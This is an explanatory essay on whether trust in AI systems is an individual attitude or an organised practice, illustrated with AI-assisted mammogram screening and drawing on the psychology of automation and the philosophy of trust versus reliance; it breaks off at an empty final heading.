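# Trust in human–AI systems: a state of mind or a practice

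## What is in dispute when people speak of trusting an AI system

Researchers in psychology, engineering, philosophy and the sociology of work study when people act on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces, whether they should, and what part trust plays. They disagree about what trust is. Some see it as a state of mind in the person who uses the system, while others think it lies in how a workplace organises its people, tools, records and checks. Both views can be applied to breast cancer screening, where some radiologists now work with image-reading software.

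### A mark on a mammogram

A radiologist is reading mammograms. Her worklist shows that the software has given one woman's examination a risk score of 10, the top of its scale. She first looks at the images without the software's marks and sees nothing she would act on. Then she switches on the marks and sees two, one on a cluster of calcifications (small calcium deposits) and one on a patch of soft tissue, each with its own score. She must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. A recall could put a healthy woman through needless worry and perhaps a biopsy, but if the woman has cancer and is not recalled, the tumour may grow until the next round.

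*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes this way of showing scores and marks, which they used in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Suppose the radiologist's clinic follows the rules of the English screening programme, as set out in *Breast screening* (2024), the programme's guidance for image readers. Two people must read every mammogram. A reader who wants a recall must enter a reason in the programme's computer system, where the other readers can see it. When the two readers disagree, the clinic can pass the case to a third reader or a small panel. Once a year the radiologist compares her figures with those of her peers, and she takes part in reviews of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds.

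She recalls the woman. Where in all this is the trust?

A radiologist may recall a woman for further tests after software marks a spot on her mammogram. The radiologist's trust may lie in her opinion of the software: she thinks it is good at detecting calcifications, so she takes the mark seriously. But she might think little of it, after it has repeatedly marked harmless tissue, and still recall the woman because she would have to explain herself if a cancer later appeared where she had ignored a mark. If following the mark is trust, she trusts a tool she has a poor opinion of. Or she may have hardly any opinion of it. She joined last month, does as her colleagues do, and knows that a second reader will look at the images and that the yearly audit will show whether she recalls too many women. In this last case, one could say that nobody trusts the software and the clinic manages without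 trust, or that the routine of second readers, forms and audits is what trusting the software amounts to in that clinic.

### The terms, applied to the clinic

The *trustor* is the one who trusts, and the *trustee* is the person, system or arrangement trusted. The radiologist is the obvious trustor, but the woman also trusts the screening service, and the second reader may trust the first. The trustee is harder to identify. It may be the software alone, or the software together with the firm that built it, the people who chose its settings and the colleagues who check the results. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), a paper on trust in AI as a moral relationship, describes accounts in which people trust a whole assembly of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms, and never an AI system by itself. (Accountability means being able, and liable to be asked, to show others that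 one acted properly.) Widening the trustee does not by itself make trust something other than a state of mind, because the radiologist can hold an attitude towards a whole screening service as easily as towards a program.

*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, whatever one thinks of it. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, a review of 1,156 articles, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions, and they allow that people may rely on a system they trust little or not at all. The radiologist relies on the software if she recalls the woman because of the mark, or if she spends less time on unmarked images. A clinic can also rely on the software before anyone reads the images. In the Swedish trial, the clinic used the software's score to set how many radiologists read an examination: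 one for scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10. Lång and colleagues recorded 44.3 per cent less reading work than under standard double reading, and the saving did not depend on any reader choosing, case by case, to rely on the software.

*Trustworthiness* means the qualities of a trustee that make trust in it well placed. The software would be trustworthy if it found cancers, left healthy tissue unmarked, and kept doing so with this clinic's machines and patients. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, separates actual from perceived trustworthiness, because people can miss such qualities in a system that has them and see them in one that doesn't. In the clinic, a good result may also reflect more than the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström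 and colleagues, 2026) reports from the completed MASAI trial that AI-supported screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent under standard double reading, with no difference in how often it cleared healthy women, but these figures measure the combined performance of the radiologists, the software and the sorting rule.

*Automation bias* consists of errors that people make because an automated aid was wrong or gave no alert, and would not have made without it. The radiologist makes such an error if the marked calcifications are harmless and she would have passed the images on her own, or if she misses a tumour that the software left unmarked but would have caught it reading alone. Missing marks are common by design, because the Swedish team showed marks only on examinations with a score of 8 or more, about 30 per cent of the total, to avoid disturbing the reading. A single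 error is hard to classify as automation bias because one has to know what she would have decided without the aid. Her first look, without marks, gives some indication, but she had already seen the score.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, instead defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems. The definition by errors is more useful here because it leaves open whether the cause is the reader's attitude, her workload or the way the clinic sorts its cases. Such errors do occur, at least in the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions from a simulated AI misled even very experienced mammogram readers.

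Finally, a *human-in-the-loop system* is one in which a person must review, correct or approve what the AI produces before or while it takes effect. The clinic is such a system, since the software cannot recall anyone. EDITH, a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, compares two such arrangements with ordinary double reading. The trial's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes both. In one, the software searches the images for missed cancers after an expert has read them. In the other, the software rates the images beforehand, and a low rating means that one expert checks them instead of two, so the amount of human checking depends partly on the output being checked. The organisers also tell participants that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection, which seems to refer to decisions to recall, since only one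 expert checks images with a low rating.

### Two accounts of trust

On the *cognitive account*, trust is an individual's mental state, such as a belief, an attitude or a willingness to be vulnerable. The radiologist trusts the software if she expects it to help her find cancers when she cannot be sure of the answer and something is at stake, and this expectation guides whether she follows the software's marks. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a definition of this type, which Everett and colleagues still count among the most commonly cited.

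On the *practice-based account*, trust consists in, or is sustained by, shared and organised ways of acting rather than one person's state of mind. A practice is a recognisable, shared way of doing something, such as double reading, that participants can perform well or badly and be held to. On this view, the clinic trusts the software to the extent that it regularly uses the software's marks in its work and deals with the wrong ones, through its readers, forms, panels and audits.

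In *Formative evaluation and the calibration of trust in critical care AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference in science and technology studies, Burns, Montgomery and Docherty write that much of the literature treats trust as an "individual cognitive disposition" for researchers to measure once a system is in place. They propose to see it instead as a "situated sociotechnical accomplishment", something people bring about by fitting practices, infrastructures and institutional expectations to one another. They used documents, interviews and focus groups to study a tool for detecting heart attacks in intensive care while it was being developed, so the clinicians and data scientists who took part were discussing a tool they imagined using. The abstract is good evidence that the dispute exists today, but it states one side's position and does little to establish that the position is right.

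Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, take the same view, based on fieldwork among British air traffic controllers. They describe trust in technology as a "socio-material relation" between people, their work practices and their tools, meaning that people and material things shape one another in use. The two papers are not quite independent, because Procter is also a convenor of the conference panel where Burns and her co-authors presented their work, *Understanding the impact of decision-support AI technologies on medical practice* (Ocquidant, Grosjean and colleagues).

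Everett and colleagues, writing from psychology, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that trust cannot be found in computer code or regulations because it is "a product of human impression formation". Yet they also call trust in AI a socially embedded process. And one of the controllers Procter and Rouncefield interviewed described situations in which to watch a tool used in controlling "and not fully trust it", which sounds very much like a report of an attitude. Both sides therefore accept that attitudes and surroundings are involved, but they disagree about which of the two is trust.

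Some of the differences between these accounts are hard to see because they use the same words. Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do, while Burns and colleagues use it for a process that runs through the design, development and anticipated use of a tool. A radiologist whose confidence in the software fits its accuracy is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense, even if she had no part in any such process.

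### Four questions that run together

The complaint about a "cognitive disposition" measured after the fact combines two complaints, one about what trust is and one about how researchers study it. It helps to separate four questions: what trust is, what explains reliance, how researchers can study trust, and how people should design a system in which humans work with AI. An answer to one may make certain answers to the others more natural, but it does not settle them.

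Some philosophers argue on conceptual grounds that people cannot trust an AI. They hold that genuine trust requires a trustee with motives such as good will, so people can only rely on an AI, much as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues report this argument and reply that whether people nevertheless treat AI systems as things to trust is a separate question. That seems correct. If the philosophers are right, the radiologist's state of mind needs a different name, but she still recalls the same patients.

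Even if everyone agreed that trust is an attitude, that attitude might not explain what radiologists do. The Swedish trial instructed readers to recall the women in the top 1 per cent of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. An enthusiast for the software and a sceptic who both followed that instruction would recall most of the same women. Lee and See say that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, and they mention operators who trust the automation but lack the time to engage it. Conversely, someone who holds that trust lies in the clinic's routine may find that, among readers who share the same routine, opinions of the software account for most of the difference in how often they follow it.

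Questionnaires suit the study of attitudes, and ethnography (prolonged observation of people in their own setting, usually with interviews and documents) suits the study of practices. The division isn't strict, since ethnographers also hear people's opinions and a screening audit uses numbers to measure how well a practice is going. The EDITH study team will count cancers, recalls and workload and will also ask how women and staff feel about the AI, so both sides of the dispute should be able to use its results. But method still limits what researchers can find. Benk and colleagues excluded from their review any study that measured trust in something other than the AI, such as the organisation that provides it. This is a reasonable way to limit a review, but nobody could learn from articles selected this way whether a radiologist's trust in the software is really trust in the hospital that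 bought it.

The choice of design depends on aims as well as facts. A hospital manager who accepts the cognitive account may still decide that a second reader is the best protection against a wrong mark, and not try to change anyone's attitudes. Procter and Rouncefield take the practice side, yet they recommend improving what individuals know, by training controllers in the strengths and weaknesses of new tools and making the tools' behaviour easier to understand. The clinic must also decide how many healthy women it is prepared to recall for each additional cancer it finds. The EDITH organisers warn participants that the software may highlight more areas than human experts do, that some of these will not be cancer, and that more women may have to come back for tests. Whether that is acceptable is a question of screening policy, and people who hold either account of trust could answer it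 either way.

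## Trust as an attitude of the individual user

Research on AI often uses two definitions of trust, which *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes as the most cited. Both place trust in one person's mind. The first comes from management research on people who work together, and defines trust as a willingness to take a risk. The second, Lee and See's, comes from engineering research on people who supervise machines, and defines trust as an attitude that comes before any such willingness.

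### Willingness and attitude

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. The trustor expects the other person to do something that matters to her and is willing to depend on it, whether or not she can monitor or control that person. For example, a supervisor who trusts an employee is willing to let him handle an important account. Handing over the account is a further step, because the supervisor can be willing to take the risk without ever taking it.

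Three perceived qualities of the trustee increase this willingness. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a supervisor may trust an employee to analyse figures but not to approach a customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the trustor good for reasons other than profit, and integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor accepts. A person can have one of these qualities without the others. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company may harm a junior colleague's career, and an able, honest mentor who feels no attachment to her may use what she admits about her mistakes to benefit the company. Mayer and colleagues add the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most when she knows nothing yet about the trustee. The trustor acts if her trust is greater than the risk she sees in the situation, which she judges separately from her view of the trustee.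 The outcome then changes her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity.

On this definition, people can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. A radiologist who thinks little of the software, and follows its marks only because she would otherwise have to explain herself, relies on it without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a trustee who, in the trustor's eyes, acts by choice, and they say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Software that marks mammograms seems to fall somewhere between a colleague and the weather, so it is less clear what would count as trusting it.

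Lee and See avoid this difficulty by allowing the trustee to be a machine. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They also place trust earlier in the process that leads to action. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they hold that beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Trust is then an attitude, willingness an intention, and reliance a behaviour. They separate these because other things also shape intentions, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill. A radiologist who stops following the software's marks because her own reading has improved may think as well of the software as before. If "trust" meant her willingness to follow it, researchers would have to say that her trust had fallen.

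Wisniewski and her co-authors try to join the two definitions. Someone may say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, which expresses an attitude, and still take her usual road, which expresses an intention. Wisniewski and her colleagues call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and propose that people weigh it against perceived risk, meaning what they expect to gain or lose without the system's help. This determines whether they are willing to use the system. The radiologist would be willing to follow a mark if she expected to do better with it than without it.

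The two models don't quite fit together. In Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, people weigh their willingness to be vulnerable against the risk, and the result is an action, whereas in Wisniewski and colleagues' model they weigh an attitude, and the result is a willingness. To reconcile the two, Wisniewski and colleagues read "trust" in a key sentence of the 1995 paper as "perceived trustworthiness". Mayer and colleagues themselves blur the distinction at one point by calling willingness to be vulnerable an attitude. The difference matters for anyone designing a questionnaire, but much less for the dispute over whether trust is a state of mind, because attitudes and intentions both belong to individuals.

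The Italian cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed the most explicit theory of this kind, set out in *Trust Theory* (2010). In their theory, the trustor has a goal and believes that the trustee can do what the goal requires, that it will do so, and that she needs the trustee or is better off relying on it. The more strongly she holds these beliefs, the more she trusts. Only something with goals and beliefs can trust anything, so a clinic could trust the software only if it had goals and beliefs of its own. The theory also implies fairly clearly that the radiologist who joined last month and simply copies her colleagues does not trust the software, unless one credits her with beliefs about it that she has never put into words.

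### From information to reliance and back

Lee and See are less exact about what trust consists of but explain more about how it changes. When the clinic has just bought the software, the radiologist starts with three kinds of information about it. Performance is what the software does, such as how many cancers it marked at another hospital. Process is how it works, for instance whether it compares a woman's new images with her old ones. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the clinic is using it for that. Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence, which are qualities people look for in one another. They say a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

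She forms beliefs about the software from this information and from what colleagues say, and these beliefs lead to trust. Her trust, along with her workload, her confidence in her own reading and the risk she perceives, shapes what she intends to do, perhaps to look again at anything the software scores highly. Whether she carries out that intention depends on factors such as how much time she has and whether someone has configured the software correctly. Once she relies on the software, she sees how well it performs, and the process begins again with this new information.

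Trust affects whether an operator uses a system, and using it affects trust, so small initial differences can grow. An operator who distrusts a system leaves it switched off, learns nothing about it and has no reason to trust it more. One who initially trusts it slightly more switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it further. She may then check it less often and miss some of its faults. The strength of this effect depends on the type of automation. A radiologist can judge the software's marks even if she gives them no weight, but an operator who has taken manual control of a pump cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in such controllers does not fully recover when they become more reliable.

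People can come to trust a system through different processes, even when they have the same information. In the analytic process, the radiologist reasons from evidence, for example by comparing the software's past results with her own. In the analogical process, she puts the software into a category and trusts it as she trusts other members, perhaps because a regulator has approved it or a colleague speaks well of it. This takes less effort, but the trust can collapse when the situation is unusual and the category no longer fits. In the affective process, trust comes from feeling. Lee and See quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds, smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when a computer system separated him from them.

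They regard feeling as the strongest of the three influences and call trust ultimately an affective response, so the "cognitive account", despite its name, does not reduce trust to calculation. Their evidence is fairly indirect. Much of it comes from gambling tasks in which patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could reason but kept making bad choices, apparently because they lacked the emotional warnings that healthy people had. These results make it plausible that emotion also matters in relying on automation, but they do not show how much.

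### Being right on average

Lee and See want users' trust in automation to fit what the system can do, not to be as high as possible, and they describe this fit in three ways. Calibration is the match between trust and capability, which fails when trust exceeds capability (overtrust) or falls short of it (distrust). Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so it is poor when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular time or situation (temporal specificity). A radiologist with functionally specific trust might trust the software on calcifications but doubt it on soft tissue.

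An invented example shows why calibration to average accuracy is not enough. A radiologist uses software that is right on 95 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones. Of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy and 200 are hard, so the software is right on 880, or 88 per cent. The radiologist, reading alone, is right on 90 per cent of easy cases and 75 per cent of hard ones. She can tell which cases are hard and knows her own accuracy on each kind, but she expects the software to be right 88 per cent of the time on both. Her trust matches the software's average accuracy, but it is 7 percentage points too low for easy cases and 28 too high for hard ones.

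Now suppose she follows whichever she thinks more likely to be right. This leads her to choose wrongly both on easy cases, where she prefers her own judgement because 90 is more than 88, and on hard cases, where she follows the software because 88 is more than 75.

| Who decides | Right on 800 easy cases | Right on 200 hard cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on all cases | 760 | 120 | 880 |
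| Radiologist on all cases | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| Software on easy, radiologist on hard | 760 | 150 | 910 |
| Radiologist on easy, software on hard | 720 | 120 | 840 |

Although her trust is exactly right on average, she does worse than either she or the software would alone. Distinguishing easy cases from hard ones would not be enough to improve her results. If she expected the software to be right on 89 per cent of easy cases and 84 per cent of hard ones, her trust would be specific to each kind and still average 88 per cent, but its resolution would be too poor to change her choices.

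In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues analyze trust in AI in a similar way to Castelfranchi and Falcone. A person trusts an AI model to keep a particular "contract", such as being accurate on a certain kind of image, when she believes that it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. Jacovi and colleagues add that her trust is warranted only if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. In principle, one can test this by changing the ability and seeing whether her trust changes too. Suppose an update made the software much worse on calcifications, but the radiologist went on trusting it as before because her trust came from the manufacturer's good name. Her trust before the update might have been calibrated, since it could have matched the software's accuracy by luck, but it was not warranted, because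 that accuracy did not cause it.

### Experiments in a pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two of the founding experiments on trust in automation. Operators ran a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant, in which they could leave a pump under automatic control or control it by hand. The researchers varied how the pump behaved, asked the operators to rate their trust in it, and recorded how much they used the automatic control.

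Operators used automation they trusted and preferred to do the work manually when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even when it didn't affect the plant's performance. Lee and See note that a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because operators can learn to allow for a constant error.

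The basis of the ratings at different times is less certain. Muir had expected trust in machines to grow as it does in close relationships, from predictability to dependability to faith. In the experiments the order was reversed and faith came first. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they had any experience of how it performed. But when Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was the best predictor of trust at the start and remained so. The sample was small, but the result counts against any fixed order of stages. It does not bear directly on the link between trust and use, which is the more important finding for the cognitive account.

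John Lee, later the first author of the 2004 review, and Neville Moray used a similar plant to find out how trust changes over time and what else decides whether operators use automation. In their 1992 study, a fault lowered trust gradually, and trust also took time to recover. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe the change. In its simplest form, this can be written as

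dT/dt = (E − T)/τ,

where T is the operator's present trust, E is the level that her recent experience supports, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly she adjusts. If her trust stands at 90 on a scale of 100, a fault lowers E to 50, and τ is ten minutes, her trust falls to about 65 after ten minutes and 55 after twenty. A small τ means high temporal specificity, since her trust then keeps up with changes in the system.

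Lee and Moray's 1994 study added self-confidence as a factor, which John Lee (1992) had already examined in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators who had little trust in the controller and were confident of their own skill tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to leave the pump to the controller. Other researchers found that a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city, where they were more confident, than among people driving in an unfamiliar one. Measuring trust alone can therefore mislead, because if two radiologists trust the software equally, the one with more confidence in her own judgment will follow it less.

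According to Lee and See, the time-series equation from the 1994 study accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. These figures are very high for psychology, but they do not measure the effect of trust alone. The same analysis showed that reliance has inertia, so an operator who is using the automatic controller now will probably still be using it shortly afterwards, whatever she thinks of it. This inertia can account for part of the equation's predictive accuracy.

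### What the account explains

The strongest reason to accept the cognitive account is that users of the same system behave differently. Two radiologists in the same clinic have the same software, forms and audits, so none of these can by itself explain why one follows the marks more often than the other. A difference in their attitudes can explain it, and because of the loop a small initial difference may be enough. An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, kept the machine the same and changed only what people believed about it. Operators could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was another operator. This belief changed how they made the decision. Trust predicted delegation more strongly among those who knew the controller was a machine, while those who thought it was a person delegated more when they thought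 that others saw them as untrustworthy.

Trust also helps to explain reliance outside the pasteurisation plant. In a study by Drzakowski, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener if they wished. Trust increased use of the screener, as it had in the plant. It also increased monitoring, whereas Muir and Moray had found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it. Perhaps this is because students could check the screener's work only if they had first chosen to use it. Someone who trusts a system may therefore still check it. People who are disposed to trust automation are not necessarily careless either. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, against 18.7 per cent for those who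 scored low.

These studies leave some doubt about whether trust leads people to use a system or use leads them to trust it. Lee and See's loop implies that both happen. If so, a correlation between trust ratings and use cannot show how much each effect contributes. This is a reason to measure trust before people begin to use a system, and to follow it over time, more than a reason to think that trust has no effect.

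Finally, the account shows designers and managers what they can change. If the radiologist relies on the software too much, they can ask whether she has a false belief about it, has too little confidence in herself or is short of time, and the remedy will differ in each case. The radiologist in the numerical example already knows the software's average accuracy, but a display or training session that gave her separate figures for easy and hard cases might help her a great deal. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, which in her case means trusting the software more on easy cases and less on hard ones.

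### Organisation and culture as causes

Lee and See recognise that other people and institutions affect a user's trust in a machine. They say that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing anything about the particular engineer. They also describe an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted the effect. Pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. For Lee and See, regulation, gossip and training all influence trust by changing what an individual believes, feels or is disposed to do, but the trust itself remains that individual's attitude.

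Lee and See admit that researchers had done little work on this part of the model. As of 2004, nobody had studied how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for managing automation. In such a group, each person needs to judge the automation, the colleagues who may take over from it, and whether those colleagues trust it appropriately, which Lee and See call "meta trust". A second reader in breast screening is in this position if she has to decide how much weight to give a colleague's reading that the software may have influenced. Mayer and colleagues limit their model further, to one trustor and one trustee, and say that trust in a social system is beyond its scope. They also warn that strong organisational controls can inhibit trust, because people may attribute good behaviour to the controls and learn nothing about the person.

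Lee and See's larger concession is that trust tends to be less important in stable organisations that run on procedures. They say it guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation and procedures do not cover the situation. Breast screening runs partly on procedures. A radiologist deciding what to make of a faint mark can use her own judgement, and her attitude to the software may well affect what she does. But her attitude has no effect when the clinic's rules assign an examination with a low score to one reader instead of two.

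## How trust differs from reliance

Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour that trust helps to bring about. Most philosophers who write about trust instead hold that trusting someone includes relying on them, and they ask what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance: to rely on a person, a tool or a natural process such as the tide to do something is to act on the supposition that it will.

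*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) describes two cases that show why reliance alone seems too little for trust. A thief has watched a homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he plans to burgle her house next Monday. He relies on her to keep to her habit, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. A man with a chronic illness goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will ease his pain, and he seems to trust her. Both men expect someone to do something and act on that expectation, so trust must differ from reliance in some other way.

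### What trust adds

Suppose three things go wrong in the breast screening clinic. A shelf collapses and breaks a monitor. The second reader, who should judge each mammogram independently, has been copying the first reader's decisions. The software fails to mark a tumour. The radiologist relied on the shelf, the colleague and the software, but it is less clear which of them she trusted.

Annette Baier's 1986 paper "Trust and Antitrust" began much of the modern debate. For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their good will. People feel betrayed when trust fails, but only disappointed when reliance does. The people of Königsberg could rely on Immanuel Kant's regular walk to tell the time, but Kant would not have betrayed them by staying in. Neither the shelf nor the software has a will. The colleague is a harder case, because she may have no particular feeling for the radiologist and, until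 she began copying, may have read carefully because she feared the yearly audit. Baier does not count relying on someone's fear, or on motives that have nothing to do with the trustor, as trust, so on her account the radiologist may never have trusted this colleague. Yet the radiologist seems to have good reason to feel betrayed.

Karen Jones, in "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996), defines trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that the person will be, in words Hatherley quotes, "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". This gives a fairly practical test, which is whether the other party responds to being counted on. If the radiologist says that she is exhausted and is counting on the second reader today, the second reader may take extra care. The software will produce the same marks whatever she tells it,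 and the shelf will hold the same weight. But Jones's account, like Baier's, has difficulty with a colleague who reads carefully for reasons of her own.

In "Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe" (1994), Richard Holton denies that relying on someone's goodwill is enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. For Holton, someone who trusts another treats him as a person and is ready to feel betrayed if he lets her down. She can decide to take this stance without fully believing that he will do what she is relying on him to do. On this account, the radiologist trusted her colleague if she was ready to feel betrayed by that colleague. She was presumably not ready to feel betrayed by the shelf. If she would feel betrayed when the software missed a tumour, she has taken something like this stance towards a program, even if doing so is unwise.

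Katherine Hawley's "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014) best explains the case of the colleague. Hawley argues that we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it, and that we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude applies where there is no commitment, which is why the thief neither trusts nor distrusts the homeowner. The second reader committed herself to reading independently when she took the job, whatever she feels about the radiologist. The shelf has no commitments. The manufacturer may have promised that the software will reach a certain accuracy, but that commitment is the manufacturer's, not the software's.

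All four philosophers define trust by what the trustor feels, expects or believes. This puts them on the cognitive side of the dispute, although the attitude they describe is richer than Lee and See's expectation of help.

### The argument that AI cannot be trusted

Hatherley and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, use accounts of this kind to argue against the 2019 call for "trustworthy AI" by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

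1. Trusting someone to do something is more than relying on them to do it.
2. What trust adds is either an expectation that the trustee will act from certain motives, such as goodwill, or an expectation that the trustee ought to do it and would be to blame for failing.
3. An AI system has no such motives.
4. An AI system cannot bear obligations or deserve blame.
5. Therefore people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

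Ryan supports the first premise with the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they do not trust him. For the third, Ryan argues that programmers can make an AI imitate emotional reactions but that its decisions do not matter to it, so the thought that someone is counting on it cannot motivate it. He limits this argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, such as the mammogram software. Hatherley supports the fourth with the example of a fatal misdiagnosis. People would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and blaming the program would seem misguided. Hatherley compares saying that one trusts an AI to saying that one trusts the sun to rise.

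Ryan also sets out the argument as five conditions of trust. The trustor must have confidence in the trustee, believe it competent, be vulnerable to its actions, be open to feeling betrayed by it, and think that it acts from goodwill or a commitment to her. He accepts that AI can meet the first three. AI could also be trusted if trust required only rational prediction, but Ryan says that would be reliance. When a computer won't start, a lift breaks down or a dog tears up the sofa, the owner can justly feel disappointed but not betrayed. The dog is an awkward example for him, because dogs plausibly do feel goodwill towards their owners. They lack moral responsibility, however, which suggests that the fourth premise matters more to Ryan's case than the third.

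The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Ryan's last two conditions are about the trustor, who can mistakenly think that a program means her well. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. But he also observes that deceivers attract misplaced trust, and their victims clearly do trust them. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that no current mammogram software *deserves* the trust that Baier or Jones describes, but it does not show that nobody trusts such software in that way.

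Both philosophers think the distinction matters in practice. Hatherley expects that as AI overtakes doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them. Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies shift responsibility onto their products, but he accepts that people can trust the company. For example, an eBay user relies on the site's algorithms and trusts the firm, or the people in it, to deal with fraud. In the clinic, the woman could trust the radiologists and the people who run the screening service while only relying on their software.

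### Trust without an agent

In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply that Hatherley's argument simply assumes that trust is a relation between humans. In an account they proposed the same year, someone has "simple trust" in a thing if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without seeking further information about whether it can do the task. This definition sets no conditions on the trustee's motives.

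Ferrario later gave up the idea that trust is reliance plus something else. He treats trust as a property that every case of reliance has to some degree. Trust is higher when the trustor puts less effort into monitoring, which means overseeing the trustee and being ready to intervene. It is also higher when she expects a larger net gain from relying on the trustee, and that expectation grows with her confidence that the trustee will succeed. In his example, a lung specialist named Bob uses a program to judge whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob is as good as his colleagues at following the program when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But he keeps rereading its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues get the same results with less effort, so they trust the program more.

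On this account, the thief does trust the homeowner, and he trusts her more the less often he drives past to check on her. Ferrario could accept this in exchange for a concept that researchers can measure. People who have no time to check are a more serious problem. A radiologist with 40 examinations to read in the last half-hour of her shift may follow the software's marks without checking them, even if she thinks poorly of them. Her lack of monitoring raises her level of trust and her lack of confidence lowers it, so the result depends on how one weighs the two. Bob's hospital, by contrast, requires him to make certain checks whatever he thinks of the program. Ferrario answers that Bob's trust can still rise if his confidence does, but confidence is a state of mind, so the account still depends partly on attitudes. The account also makes it hard to describe Drzakowski's finding that people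 who trusted a luggage screener more monitored it more. Ferrario acknowledges that researchers have not yet run systematic empirical tests of the quantitative model.

Conceptual engineering, the philosophical study of which concepts are best for people to have, offers a different reply. A narrow concept of trust that covers only agents and a broad one that also covers tools might serve about equally well if everyone knew which was in use. Both can separate trust from reliance, explain why people act, and make some sense of the feeling of being let down. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al defends the narrow concept, arguing that trust has a specific function that is absent between humans and AI. The danger Ryan sees arises when people mix the two concepts, calling a program trustworthy in the broad sense and then treating it as responsible in the way a person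 is.

But the narrow concept also has a drawback. If software is not the kind of thing one can trust, one cannot distrust it either, and someone who doubts it can only decline to rely on it. A woman whose clinic uses software to decide how many people read her mammogram cannot decline unless she gives up screening there. If she doubts the software, it is true that she distrusts it but false that she does not rely on it, and saying that she distrusts it might prompt the clinic to answer her doubts. Ryan could reply that she should distrust the company or the clinic. That works if she knows who chose the software and its settings, but often she won't. Which way of speaking protects her better depends on how people react to the words, which philosophers cannot settle by analysis alone.

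### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

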